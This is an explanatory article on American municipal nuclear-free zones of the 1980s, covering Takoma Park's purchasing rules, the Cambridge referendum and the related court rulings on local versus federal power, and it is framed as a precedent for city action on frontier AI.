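# Municipal nuclear-free zones of the 1980s, and whether cities could take similar stands on frontier AI

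## What a municipal nuclear-free zone is and how the idea spread

A municipal nuclear-free zone is a town, city or county whose government has declared its opposition to nuclear weapons, and sometimes to reactors or radioactive cargo as well. The declaration may be a resolution, a formal statement of a council's opinion that binds nobody outside the city government, or an ordinance, a local law that can forbid conduct and carry penalties. In some places, voters adopted the measure by ballot. By late 1989, more than 160 American cities and counties had become zones, according to *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*, a 1990 law-review note. The note cautions that the name can be misleading because some zones restricted weapons and allowed reactors, others did the reverse, and many were never meant to exclude everything nuclear.

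Nuclear-free zones raised the question of what a city may do about a technology that national governments regard as their own business. The same question has since come up over artificial intelligence. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the mayor vetoed it in November 2026. Nuclear-free zones are a useful precedent because some have lasted for decades and a few led to court cases.

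### Why arms policy became a local matter

City councils ordinarily leave defense to the national government. In the early 1980s many stopped doing so, and the largest single reason was probably the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which began in 1981 with a call by the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg to "freeze and reverse the nuclear arms race". According to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection, the plan was for both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons. The campaign, a confederation of local groups, took freeze measures to the ballot in nine states and the District of Columbia in 1982. Ranney (1983) reported in *Public Opinion* that the measures won everywhere except Arizona, but that their effect on national policy remained to be seen.

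Declaring a nuclear-free zone let a town take action itself, whereas a vote for a nuclear freeze was only a request to Washington and Moscow. Schregel (2015), in *Nuclear war and the city*, compared local campaigns in Britain, New Zealand, West Germany and the United States and found that residents made two arguments for giving cities a say in defense. They argued that cities were the probable targets of a nuclear war, so their inhabitants had a direct stake in arms policy, and that ordinary people could actually take part in decisions in their home town.

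### The first American zones

The idea began outside the United States. Communities in Japan were declaring themselves nuclear-free about thirty years before the American movement peaked, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Oakland Set for Showdown With Washington Over Nuclear-Free Zone* (1989).

Hawaii County, which covers the island of Hawaii, has the best claim to being the first American nuclear-free zone, though the answer depends on what one counts. In 1981 it became the first municipality in the country to outlaw the transport or storage of radioactive material, according to *Military Exemption To Hawaiʻi Nuclear-Free Law Repealed* (Big Island Video News, 2024). The law never mentions weapons, but its definition of radioactive material includes fissile material, which is used in warheads. The council evidently thought the law could apply to the Navy, because it exempted the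 military in July 1984 after a dispute over a visit by the warship USS *Ouellet* to Hilo harbor. Schregel records that supporters of the original law tried to overturn the exemption in a November 1986 ballot and lost, 65 percent to 35. The exemption lasted until December 2024, when a council bill repealing it became law without the mayor's signature.

Campaigners later claimed two earlier efforts as the first zones. Missoula County, Montana, had an anti-nuclear campaign between 1978 and 1980, but the "nuclear free" district in its zoning regulations prohibits nuclear power facilities, not weapons. In Santa Cruz County, California, activists launched a petition in 1980 against a plant run by the missile maker Lockheed.

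Garrett Park, Maryland, a 123-acre suburb about fifteen miles from the White House, was probably the first town to ban nuclear weapons by name. In May 1982, its residents voted 245 to 46 for a resolution against transporting, storing or manufacturing them there. *Town in Maryland votes itself nuclear-free zone* (1982), in The Christian Science Monitor, described the vote as "believed to be" the first of its kind. Hawaii County had the first binding law on nuclear material, while Garrett Park's resolution was a declaration specifically against nuclear weapons.

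### How many there were, and who counted

Early zones spread slowly and took work to establish. Voters in Ashland, Oregon, adopted an ordinance in November 1982 after a petition drive that had started a year before. *Creating Nuclear Free Communities* (Skinner, 1984) is an account from inside that campaign. When Takoma Park, Maryland, passed its ordinance in December 1983, the news agency UPI reported, citing the town's own freeze task force, that the country had 32 other zones. Three of them were also in Maryland: Garrett Park, Sykesville and a village within the planned community of Columbia.

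Growth then sped up. The Nuclear Free Zone Registry, whose figures Schregel reproduces, counted 84 zones in 1984, 108 in 1985 and 132 by November 1986. By late 1989 there were about 164. These figures come from three different counters, but if they are comparable, the number of zones more than doubled in the year after Takoma Park acted and rose by only about thirty in the last three years of the decade. The movement grew fastest when public alarm about the arms race was high, and it slowed well before the Cold War ended.

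The 1989 figure came from Nuclear Free America, a Baltimore nonprofit that was the movement's clearinghouse. According to the finding aid for the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Nuclear Free America Collected Records*, it provided educational and legal resources for challenging the weapons industry and published a newsletter, *The New Abolitionist*, which printed the list of zones. The archive dates the group's closing to around 1988, which must be a little early, since the newsletter was still appearing in November 1989.

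Its list included places that had passed measures with no legal force, and others whose zones would take effect only if a Soviet sister city declared itself one too. Malibu, California, became a zone because its honorary mayor, the actor Martin Sheen, declared it one. The Los Angeles Times judged that most communities were making a symbolic gesture, many of them far from any base or defense contractor, and reported that only about 15 of the measures restricted city business with firms linked to nuclear weapons. The figure of 164 is therefore a better guide to how widely the sentiment had spread than to how much law it had produced.

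Later tallies are higher. The campaign group NuclearBan.US lists 220 towns, cities, counties and Native American nations that declared themselves zones in the 1980s. As recently as November 2022, the city council of Spokane, Washington, passed a zone ordinance that banned business with the weapons industry, according to a local campaigner whom Swanson (2023) quoted in *Make Your Town a Nuclear-Free Zone*.

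### Four types of measure

The measures fall into four types, which differ in what they require and of whom. One ordinance can contain several of them.

The simplest kind of nuclear-free zone is a declaration. Okanogan County's *Nuclear Free Zone* (1988), from rural Washington State, is two sentences long. The first reads, "The county shall be and is declared a nuclear free zone." The second makes it contrary to county policy for weapons, nuclear power plants or waste repositories to be "positioned, tested or located" there. The declaration creates no offense and sets no penalty, so it expresses the county's disapproval but would not punish a company for building warhead parts there.

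An activity ban goes much further, because it forbids private parties to do certain work within the city limits. Under the City of Baltimore's *Nuclear weapons work prohibited*, no person may knowingly "design, produce, deploy, launch, maintain, or store nuclear weapons or components of nuclear weapons" in the city. Anyone with an existing contract for such work had three years to stop, and nobody else could start. The City of Chicago's *Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* lists the same verbs in the same order, which suggests that both cities worked from a common model. Chicago, however, allowed two years, exempted the federal government, and expressly permitted basic research, whereas Boulder, Colorado, extended its ban to research and development.

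Contract and investment rules bar the city itself from buying from, or investing in, a class of firms, but don't restrict what those firms do. Jersey City's *Nuclear-Free Zone* provides that the mayor and council "shall not do business with or award any municipal contract to" anyone engaged in producing nuclear weapons. Backers of Takoma Park's 1983 ordinance said it was the first in the country to keep city funds out of the weapons industry. A rule like this can affect a company with no premises in the city, provided the city buys from it, but the company can lose only the city's business. The city can lose too, since the excluded supplier may be the cheapest or the only one.

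Transport and notice rules cover material passing through a jurisdiction. The *General Welfare* chapter of the Hawaii County code makes it unlawful "to transport radioactive material within or through the County" by road, rail, water or air. Each violation is a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in jail, or both. The code exempts medical treatment, biomedical research and approved commercial devices. A milder rule allows shipments but requires advance notice. Oakland, California, whose voters adopted one of the broadest zones in the country in 1988, undertook to regulate shipments of weapons and hazardous radioactive material and to inform its citizens beforehand.

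Oakland's ordinance also banned weapons production and reactors in the city, and barred the city from contracting with or investing in firms that did weapons work. The neighboring City of Berkeley's *Nuclear Free Berkeley Act* covers a similar mix, with section headings on weapons work, reactors, contracts, investments, transportation and the labelling of irradiated food. A court can strike down one clause of such an ordinance and leave another standing, so it makes little sense to ask whether the zone as a whole was lawful.

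### Where a city's power comes from

An American city has no authority of its own under the federal Constitution and gets its power from its state. The broadest part of that power is the police power, the state's general authority to make reasonable rules for public order, health, safety, welfare and morals. Speed limits and restaurant inspections rest on it, and so did the activity bans. The Boulder council used the language of the police power in the city's *Nuclear Free Zone*, finding weapons production and research "inimical to the public peace, health, safety, welfare and morals" of Boulder's people.

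How much of this power a city holds depends on its state. Many states grant their cities home rule, the authority to govern local affairs without asking the legislature for permission each time. A city without home rule generally needs a state statute that allows the law it wants to pass. Even where home rule exists, the state can usually narrow or revoke it, so a legislature that dislikes a local ordinance can often override it with a statute.

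Federal law is the other limit. Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, it overrides local laws that conflict with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and it comes in three kinds. Express preemption applies when Congress writes into a statute that states and cities may not regulate a subject. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so complete that it leaves no room for local rules, even harmless ones. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws or when the local law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. When a city is using its traditional police power, courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace local law unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". If they guess wrong, Congress can correct them with a new statute.

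The main statute on nuclear matters is the Atomic Energy Act, which leaves states and localities free to regulate only "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". Whether a state or local law is valid can therefore depend on the reason given for it. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld a California moratorium on new nuclear power plants because the state's stated purpose was economic, since the plants might become ruinously expensive without somewhere to put the waste. The stated purpose of Hawaii County's ordinance, by contrast, is to protect residents "from radiation exposure", the one purpose the Act reserves to the federal government. The county council passed it even though the county's own lawyer had advised in October 1980 that it would be invalid, according to a later Hawaii County memorandum. The state's attorney general eventually agreed with the lawyer, in an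 opinion that the Hawaii State Legislature notes beside its statutes. But that opinion was advice, not a court judgment, and the law stayed in the county code, where the council was still amending it in 2024.

Local rules on cargo had better prospects. The federal Hazardous Materials Transportation Act, as it stood in the 1980s, displaced only local rules that were inconsistent with federal ones or unduly burdened commerce. New York City kept its rules on which routes tank trucks carrying hazardous gas could take through the city. A rule that required notice or set a route might survive that test, while a flat ban like Hawaii County's would be less likely to.

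Weapons raised a further difficulty that reactors did not. The Constitution gives Congress the power to provide for the common defense, to raise armies and to maintain a navy. The Supreme Court has called this power "broad and sweeping", and as early as 1871 it held federal control over the raising of armies to be "plenary and exclusive". On the strictest reading, the Constitution itself bars a local law that hinders national defense, even if no federal statute conflicts with it and the city is sincerely worried about safety. On a more lenient reading, a city may still use its ordinary powers to protect its residents if the effect on defense is indirect and slight. State courts in New York and Massachusetts took opposite sides on this in 1985. The federal government first challenged a zone in court in September 1989, when it sued Oakland. By then most of the other zones had been law for years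 without a judge reviewing them.

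## Takoma Park, 1983: rules on city contracts and investments

Takoma Park, Maryland, a city of about 18,000 people bordering Washington, D.C., has one of the nuclear-free zones that apparently never came before a judge. Like many others, its ordinance bans nuclear weapons work, but the clauses with the most practical effect cover the city's own purchases. Those clauses are still in force more than forty years later.

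### How the ordinance passed

The city council passed the ordinance unanimously on December 12, 1983. One online copy gives the date as December 8, but the city's pages and UPI's report support the 12th. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had aired the day before the sponsors introduced the ordinance. Discussion of a zone had begun earlier, but Jay Levy, who later chaired the city's nuclear-free committee, told IT World Canada that the film helped the ordinance pass.

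Hundreds of residents supported the measure, according to the mayoral proclamation *Honoring the Forty Year Anniversary of Takoma Park's Nuclear-Free Zone* (Searcy, 2023). An eight-year-old boy told the council he was scared to grow up on a planet under threat from a nuclear fireball. Representatives of the Democratic Socialists of America and Psychologists for Social Responsibility also testified in favor. The Takoma Park Nuclear Freeze Task Force was probably the main local group behind the measure, since the ordinance gave it a role in drafting the city's investment policy. One resident, Joe Learner, spoke against the ordinance, asking whether the city meant to stop someone from designing a device that could call missiles back after launch.

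The backers' claim to a national first rested on the task force's statement that no other zone in the country had any provision on city finances. The claim is stronger for contracts than for investments. The City of Takoma Park's *Takoma Park, MD Nuclear Free Zone Act* (1983) barred the city from awarding contracts to weapons producers and required each contractor to sign a notarized statement that it was not one. On investments, it only required the city administrator, the task force and other citizen groups to propose a policy for the council to consider. The city's later descriptions differ. Searcy's proclamation called the ordinance the first in the country to prohibit such investments, whereas the City of Takoma Park's *TKPK Nuclear-Free Zone* (2024) calls the city "one of the first".

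The 1983 text also required the mayor and council to send a copy every year to the US president, the Soviet premier and the ambassadors of all nuclear states. They also had to pick a Soviet town of about 17,000 people, ideally within twenty miles of Moscow, and urge it to take similar action. These duties stayed in the city code until 2021, nearly thirty years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### What the code requires today

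The present law, chapter 14.04 of the Takoma Park city code, begins by banning anyone from producing nuclear weapons in the city or keeping equipment, components or supplies there for producing them. The ban is broad because the code defines "production" to include research, design, testing, storage, transportation and disposal. A component counts even if it isn't radioactive, as long as its designers knowingly meant it to help a nuclear weapon operate, launch, find its target or detonate. Learner's device for recalling missiles would probably fall under the ban, since it would be part of a missile's guidance.

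The investment clause is the weakest part of the chapter. It requires the council to "consider a socially responsible investment policy" that addresses any holdings in the weapons industry, so the council could comply by considering such a policy and rejecting it.

The contract rule is much stricter. The city may not knowingly give a contract, award or purchase order to a nuclear weapons producer, or knowingly buy or lease a producer's goods from anyone else, such as a dealer. The definition of a producer includes parent companies, subsidiaries and federal agencies, which seems to mean that a maker of office equipment can be barred because a sister company works on nuclear weapons. The rule covers goods that a producer made "wholly or primarily", but exempts used goods once more than a quarter of their useful life has passed.

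To help staff apply the rule, each contractor must give the city clerk a notarized statement that it is not knowingly a producer. The council must also choose a source each year that maintains a list of producers, although a firm missing from the list may still be one. The city must phase out any producers' goods it already owns, but it may keep buying parts and service for them during their normal life if it can find no alternative.

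The council may waive the contract rule for one purchase by majority vote. It must first determine, after "a diligent good-faith search", that the city cannot reasonably get a necessary good or service from anyone but a weapons producer. The city manager must give at least 14 days' public notice, and the council must hold a hearing. In deciding whether an alternative is reasonable, the council considers whether the purchase is vital to health or safety and how much more the alternative would cost, but cost cannot be the only consideration. In an emergency, the city may buy first, but the city manager must notify the council within three working days.

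The chapter does not restrict nuclear medicine, smoke detectors or luminous watches. It also states that it does not interfere with the First Amendment or with Congress's power to provide for the common defense. The drafters evidently foresaw a constitutional challenge, but this disclaimer would probably not save a clause that obstructed federal policy.

Any violation is a Class B offense under the city code. Residents can also ask a court for an injunction, and if the court grants one, it must award them costs and attorney's fees. This lets residents enforce the contract rule against the city government, which would otherwise police itself.

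### The library's computers

In 2012 Takoma Park bought computers that its own law prohibited. The city ran a public Computer Learning Center with ten workstations in each of two rooms and four more in a room for older residents. The center's supplier since 2005 had been Userful, a Calgary company that sold a ready-made system for running several public workstations on the free operating system Linux. According to the City of Takoma Park's *Granting a Waiver of Provisions of the Nuclear Free Zone Act* (2012), staff found the system reliable, and it needed so little attention that one employee could run the center alone.

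The city signed a new contract with Userful on January 4, 2012. Userful had certified, as required, that it had no involvement in the nuclear weapons industry, but the certificate did not cover the hardware it used. When the computers arrived in late April, the library's staff realized that they were made by Hewlett-Packard (HP), which was on the city's list of weapons producers because of its defense contracts.

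On May 14 the city clerk asked the council for a waiver and informed the Nuclear-Free Takoma Park Committee, the residents who then oversaw the law. On May 23 the library director explained that Userful could adapt its system to a different make of computer, but this would be slow and expensive, and Takoma Park would get worse technical support as the only customer with that version. The council also heard that no other system would be suitable, because this one ran open-source programs and could support more than thirty languages at once.

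At its meeting on June 5, the Nuclear Free Takoma Park Committee (2012) advised the council to refuse, largely because the library had not answered its request for more information. A resident who used the library's computers had also objected. The committee's evidence against HP was fairly thin. The committee cited a recent contract to provide cloud computing to the US Army and reasoned that such services could support nuclear weapons, which falls well short of showing that HP made weapons or their components.

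The council held its hearing on June 18 and granted the waiver the same day, for the length of the Userful contract. It also directed staff to encourage Userful to adapt the system to hardware that complied with the law. The council's resolution mentions no new search for another supplier and relies on Userful's status as the sole source, which the council had last reaffirmed in 2011. Levy believed that the council should grant waivers only for public health and safety, which would have ruled this one out. But the city had already signed the contract and received the machines, so a refusal would have caused more disruption than at any earlier stage.

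Levy said in 2012 that the council had granted only three waivers in 29 years. One was Ordinance 2002-10, which appears without details in the City of Takoma Park's *Ordinance List and Disposition Table*. The next ordinance in the table authorized buying voice radios for the police, and Motorola was on the list of producers, so the waiver may have been for the radios.

The low count could mean that the rule is little burden to the city. Its IT manager, Abel Castillo, said the city had no trouble finding suppliers, even though IBM was on the list too, and that it bought Acer computers. But the low count could also mean that some prohibited purchases go unnoticed. Contractors fill in the certificate about themselves, not about the makers of everything they supply, and the HP machines were discovered only because somebody looked at them on delivery.

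The list was also eight years out of date. Nuclear Free America, the movement's clearinghouse, had compiled it partly from federal procurement codes that identified weapons suppliers. Richard Torgerson, the group's president when it issued its last list in 2004, said that the Bush administration had stopped disclosing the codes. Torgerson still thought the 2004 list was the most reliable information available, and the committee voted unanimously to keep using it. A city that relies on an old list can miss new producers and keep excluding companies that have left the business.

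Baltimore's rule demands less, so it needs no waivers. The City of Baltimore's *Nuclear-free purchasing by City* requires departments to make "good faith efforts" to avoid weapons manufacturers "whenever practicable". A Baltimore department in the library's position could probably have kept the computers without asking anyone. Takoma Park's rule is harder to follow, but it forced the city to explain the purchase in public.

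### The citizen committee and the dispute over ending it

The online text of the 1983 act did not provide for waivers or a committee. The council seems to have added both later, though a 2024 city ordinance describes the committee as part of the original act. An older version of the code, the City of Takoma Park's *Takoma Park Nuclear-Free Zone Act*, called for a committee of seven residents with experience in science, research, finance, law, peace and ethics. They reviewed the city's contracts and investments, prepared the yearly list of producers, and educated the public. They were also supposed to help look for alternatives before anyone sought a waiver. The council had to give them 30 days' notice before considering a waiver, but it could disregard their advice, as it did over the library's computers.

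In September 2005, the city expected trains carrying high-level nuclear waste to start passing through within two years, on their way to a federal repository. The City of Takoma Park's *Takoma Park, MD Adding Transportation of Radioactive Materials to Nuclear Free Zone* (2005) added a finding that such shipments endangered the public and gave the committee the additional task of recommending ways to protect residents. It placed no restriction on the railroad. This was cautious, since federal law would probably have overridden a local ban, but it left the city with only advice and public education.

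In 2021 the council rewrote chapter 14.04. It dropped the letters to foreign leaders and replaced the committee's 30-day notice of a proposed waiver with the present 14-day notice to the public. The council was also reviewing all its volunteer bodies that year, to make them more effective and attract new members, according to *Second Reading Ordinance* (Dyballa, Kostiuk and Searcy, 2021). The nuclear-free committee continued for a while. The council reappointed members that October (Takoma Park City Council, 2021) and was still discussing the committee's status the following June (Takoma Park City Council, 2022).

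On August 2, 2023, the council declined to appoint or reappoint anyone to the committee. The Takoma Park City Council (2023) voted unanimously to ask the city attorney how to assign the committee's "still relevant tasks" to other parts of city government. An ordinance to remove the committee from the city code passed its first reading on January 17, 2024, and came up for a final vote a week later. The City of Takoma Park's *Chapter 2.16* now lists the committee's three sections as repealed.

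*Ordinance Amending the City Code to Remove Provisions* (Dyballa and Cornbrooks, 2024), which a council member and the city attorney prepared, sets out the city's case. City staff had already taken over many of the committee's functions, and the committee had very rarely used others. The council wanted its committees to reflect the diversity of the city's residents and no longer thought the nuclear-free policy needed a standing committee. It promised to keep the zone and support educational work led by residents.

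Former committee members launched a petition to reinstate the committee. Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group based in the city, set out their case in *Keep Takoma Park nuclear-free!* Two of the group's staff had served on the committee. The group argued that independent oversight by residents made the ordinance the "gold standard" among nuclear-free laws, and that without it the city might weaken the law or fail to follow it. It cited the city's banking as evidence. The city proposed to follow *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a report on nuclear weapons producers and their financiers, yet it had kept its money with SunTrust and then Truist for years, even after the committee suggested other banks.

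The library computer case supports the city's side of this argument, because library staff noticed the problem and reported it. The banking complaint is better evidence for the petitioners. The investment clause doesn't forbid the city from using a bank that lends to weapons makers, so residents who object have little basis for a lawsuit. They need someone to keep raising the matter, which was the committee's job. Staff can check a supplier against a list, but they are less likely to press their own employer to change banks.

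The council has continued to take positions on nuclear weapons without changing the city's purchasing rules. In March 2018 it declared that the city complied with the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the United States has not signed. NuclearBan.US described this as mostly a formality, since the ordinance already met the treaty's terms. In July 2024, months after the vote on the committee, the council passed a resolution urging the United States to seek a verifiable agreement among nuclear states to eliminate their arsenals. The resolution also called for an end to the president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and the cancellation of plans to replace the whole U.S. arsenal.

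### Whether the law allows such a rule

A private customer may refuse to buy from a weapons maker for any reason. Under the market participant doctrine, a government acting as an ordinary buyer or seller has part of that freedom, because it is exempt from some limits that apply to it as a regulator. Those limits come from the Commerce Clause of the Constitution, which gives Congress power over trade among the states and which courts also read as restricting local laws that impede that trade. The U.S. Supreme Court (1983) applied the doctrine to a city in *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers*. Boston's mayor had ordered that city residents make up at least half the workforce on city-funded projects, and the Court held that the Commerce Clause did not prevent this.

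The U.S. Supreme Court set an important limit on the doctrine in *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations et al. v. Gould* (1986). The case concerned a Wisconsin law that barred the state for three years from buying from any firm found to have broken federal labor law three times in five years. Gould, a company based in Illinois, was barred because of violations by former divisions located outside Wisconsin.

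The justices unanimously rejected Wisconsin's argument that it was only choosing how to spend its money. The state had conceded that it meant to deter violations, so its purchasing ban worked as an extra penalty on conduct that Congress had given a federal board to police. The Court called the ban "tantamount to regulation". It added that the market participant doctrine reflects concerns particular to the Commerce Clause and does not give states a general right to act where Congress has legislated. The justices accepted that some purchasing policies with a moral or social aim would touch only matters of "peripheral concern" to a federal statute, and that those could be allowed.

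In *Taming the New Breed of Nuclear Free Zone Ordinances* (1988), the lawyers Patrick Borchers and Paul Dauer argued that nuclear contract rules exceed this limit. They gave three reasons why such rules were unenforceable. The rules conflict with statutes that require local governments to give contracts to the "lowest responsible bidder". They effectively regulate nuclear weapons production, which the Atomic Energy Act reserves to the federal government. They also intrude on federal control of military and foreign affairs by making it harder for Washington to carry out its weapons policies.

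The first objection depends on state law, so its force varies from place to place, and a state legislature could remove it. The federal objections are more serious, and the best reply to them comes from the anti-apartheid movement. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *American Constitutionalism*, more than 150 states and localities refused to buy from companies doing business in South Africa before the federal government adopted sanctions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of South African Divestment Statutes Enacted by State and Local Governments* examined such contract bans and laws requiring public pension funds to sell their shares in these companies. It concluded that they "survive constitutional scrutiny", partly because of the market participant doctrine. The department issued the opinion on April 9, 1986, six weeks after *Gould*, so the federal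 government's own lawyers did not think that decision had invalidated every purchasing rule with a political purpose.

A defender of Takoma Park can add that its contract rule, unlike Wisconsin's, does not punish violations of federal law, and that a small city's choice of computers has no measurable effect on the nuclear arsenal. But *Gould* weakens the point about size, because the Court worried that if one state could impose such a ban, others could too, and each would further reduce federal control. A rule against weapons makers is also harder to defend than one against companies trading with South Africa, because the federal government buys the weapons.

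The Supreme Court returned to political purchasing rules in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, whose military government was widely accused of human rights abuses. Three months after the state passed its law, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma. The Court unanimously struck down the state law as an obstacle to the federal one. Congress had let the president tighten or lift sanctions, exempted some kinds of business, and told the president to work out a common strategy with other countries. The president could not adjust the Massachusetts restrictions, and they applied even to companies whose business Congress had exempted.

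*Crosby* is less of a problem for nuclear contract rules than it first appears, because the Court based its decision on a conflict with a particular statute. Congress has passed no comparable law on how much economic pressure cities may put on weapons producers. The justices also noted that they had never ruled on the South African measures, so the Court has neither approved nor rejected the Justice Department's view of them. A city that refused to buy from certain AI companies would likewise need to know what Congress had enacted on the subject.

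At least one court has ruled on a nuclear contract rule, and the city lost. In August 1990 a federal trial judge struck down most of Oakland's ordinance, including its contract and investment clauses, according to *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*. The judge relied on the federal government's war powers, which can override a local law even when no federal statute conflicts with it. The ruling bound only Oakland, and Takoma Park's ordinance is narrower, but its findings could still help a challenger. In one, the city presents the ordinance as a way to end the community's "complicity" in preparing for nuclear war, which sounds like a buyer's decision about its own conduct. But in another, the city hopes that local governments can help push the United States toward disarmament, and a judge who followed the Oakland ruling could treat that as an attempt to change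 federal defense policy.

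## Cambridge and New York, 1983 to 1985: two ballot measures and two court rulings

A month before Takoma Park acted, voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected an ordinance that would have shut down nuclear weapons work already under way in their city. By then 31 American communities had become nuclear-free zones, ten of them with binding laws, according to Physics Today's *Cambridge nixes ban on nuclear-weapons activity*. None of those laws had threatened existing weapons work. Two court cases followed in 1985, one about a Cambridge ban on testing nerve gas and the other about a proposed vote in New York City. They were almost the only case law relevant to local zones until the federal government sued Oakland.

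### The Cambridge referendum

In 1981 Cambridge was one of the first cities to support a nuclear freeze, and its council was the first local body to reject federal civil defense programs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Petition Drive Begun for Nuclear Vote* (1983). In the spring of 1983 a local campaign sponsored by the peace group Mobilization for Survival began collecting the 4,000 signatures it needed to put the Nuclear Free Cambridge Act on the November ballot.

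The act forbade any person, university, laboratory or other entity to "engage in work the purpose of which is" the making of nuclear weapons or their components. It covered every stage of that work, from research, testing and evaluation to storage and disposal. It set a penalty of up to $5,000 and 60 days in jail for each offense, and allowed residents to sue violators. The ban would have started on October 1, 1985, giving firms almost two years to convert to other work. It exempted nuclear medicine and basic research whose primary purpose was not to develop nuclear weapons.

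The campaign initially targeted about 60 firms but soon focused on one, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. Draper had split off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) during the Vietnam War, and it designed guidance systems for the MX and Trident II missiles. It received about $120 million a year from the Defense Department. Company officials said 85 percent of its work went toward nuclear weapons, as Scillesinger reported in *City Council Jeopardizes Nuke-Free Referendum*. Draper said it would leave Cambridge if the measure passed.

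The ban would have affected about 1,500 of Draper's 1,800 employees, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Initiative to halt local nuclear-weapons development fails in Cambridge, Mass* (1983). Only 180 employees lived in Cambridge, so most of those whose jobs were at risk had no vote. Supporters also cited the 180 figure to argue that the ban would do the city little harm.

Draper organized a committee, Citizens Against Research Bans, to fight the measure, with the Harvard historian Ernest May as its chairman. The committee began campaigning in August and lobbied to keep the question off the ballot. Draper employees challenged the petition signatures before a state commission, which ruled that it had no jurisdiction. The city council split four to four on whether to let the measure go forward, and lawyers disagreed about whether it needed the council's approval, but the question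 still reached the voters.

### The academic freedom objection

The best argument Draper's committee had was about research rather than missiles, as its name suggested. In *Bok's Letter on Referendum* (1983), Harvard's president, Derek Bok, wrote that as far as he knew, nobody at Harvard was trying to develop nuclear weapons. He opposed the act because he thought its wording could apply to scholars who studied arms negotiations or how to avoid nuclear war. The act exempted only "basic research," and much of their work was not basic. A professor who wrote in favor of a new weapon might also be breaking the law. Bok considered the wording far too vague for a criminal statute and thought it might violate the First Amendment.

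He also objected on principle, arguing that governments may regulate how people use knowledge but are poor judges of which knowledge is too dangerous to acquire. The act would have banned research into safety mechanisms that prevent nuclear accidents and into defenses that might make a first strike less tempting.

Mark Cogan (1983), a lawyer who had helped draft the act, called these fears "pure fantasy". He replied that the exemption protected all research not directed toward building nuclear weapons, and that the opponents were in effect claiming a constitutional right to build them. He was probably right about the arms control scholars, because a judge would have had to read the main clause very broadly to convict someone for studying a treaty. But he had no good answer on safety research, because an engineer who designs a lock to prevent accidental detonation is working on a component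 of a nuclear weapon, whatever the motive. Takoma Park's ordinance has the same problem with devices for recalling missiles.

### Why the measure lost

On November 8, 1983, the act lost by 17,331 votes to 11,667, or about 60 percent to 40. In June, a poll that Draper commissioned had found that voters favored it two to one.

Supporters blamed the defeat on their opponents' money. Citizens Against Research Bans raised $540,000, compared with an estimated $35,000 for the other side, The Harvard Crimson (1983) reported from a campaign finance filing that December. Half of the committee's money came from outside Massachusetts, and its donors included General Dynamics, Honeywell and Rockwell International. Some donors were plainly worried that other cities would copy the measure. A spokesman for Litton, a California maker of navigation systems for cruise missiles, said the company was concerned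 about its associates in Cambridge and about a nearby city council that was considering a similar measure. Mobilization for Survival put the opposing campaign's spending at $17.50 for each person who voted and called it a record.

The money paid for two public relations consultants, direct mail, telephone banks and television advertising. Years later a former campaigner, Grace Ross, complained to The Harvard Crimson about "really deceptive ads with scientists behind bars". The act did provide for jail, though the advertisements may have exaggerated who was at risk.

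Draper's vice president, Joseph O'Connor, said instead that voters had heard the arguments and decided it was a bad law. He added that liberals who supported a nuclear freeze "felt less guilty" about voting no when Bok and MIT's president, Paul Gray, came out against the measure.

The two explanations are hard to separate because the money helped to spread the arguments, and the timing fits both. About two weeks before the election, just after Bok's letter appeared, O'Connor was still giving the measure an even chance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anti-Nuke Free* (1983). His committee was then about to begin its most intensive campaigning. It also seems likely that the early support was soft. Most voters had liked the measure in the abstract, but in June few had been told that a large employer might leave, and the measure lost heavily once it had an identifiable drawback.

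### The ban on nerve agents

The organizers of the referendum had named Arthur D. Little, a research and consulting company, as one of the firms the measure would affect most. Four months after the vote, the city used an ordinary public health law against some of the company's military work.

The company had signed contracts with the Defense Department in June 1982 and September 1983 to test small quantities of chemical warfare agents. It began testing in the fall of 1983 at its Levins Laboratory, which stood beside a highway and within several hundred feet of homes and a busy commercial area. The laboratory met all federal and state standards.

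On March 13, 1984, the city's commissioner of health and hospitals banned the testing, storage, transportation and disposal of five substances anywhere in Cambridge. Three were nerve agents (soman, sarin and VX) and two were blister agents (mustard and lewisite). The ban was to last until the city had reviewed two studies of the danger. The company sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the commissioner from enforcing the ban.

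An outside consultant delivered the first study in June and declined to say whether the risk was acceptable. In September, the city's Scientific Advisory Committee found that an accidental release was "unlikely but not impossible", that it might put members of the public within range of lethal doses, and that the benefits of the research did not justify the risk. The commissioner renewed the ban that month.

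In *Arthur D. Little, Inc. v. Commissioner of Health & Hospitals* (1985), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the ban by four votes to one. The company had complained that the commissioner acted without a hearing or formal findings, and that the rule was aimed at one firm. The majority accepted that Arthur D. Little was the only firm doing the prohibited work, but reasoned that the rule was general regulation because it applied to anyone who might use the chemicals in future. Massachusetts law did not require a hearing for general regulation.

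On federal power, the majority started from a strong presumption in the city's favor, because protecting health is among a city's oldest duties. The company therefore had to show "hard evidence of conflict" with federal law, and a vague appeal to federal policy was not enough.

The company's broadest argument was that the Constitution gives national defense to the federal government and so rules out any local law that interferes with a defense program. The court agreed that the federal government controls defense but held that an incidental effect on a defense program does not by itself invalidate a local rule. Nothing suggested that a densely populated city was uniquely suited to nerve gas research. The Defense Department could do the work elsewhere, so Cambridge had barred this research only within its own limits and had not dictated what research the country might carry out.

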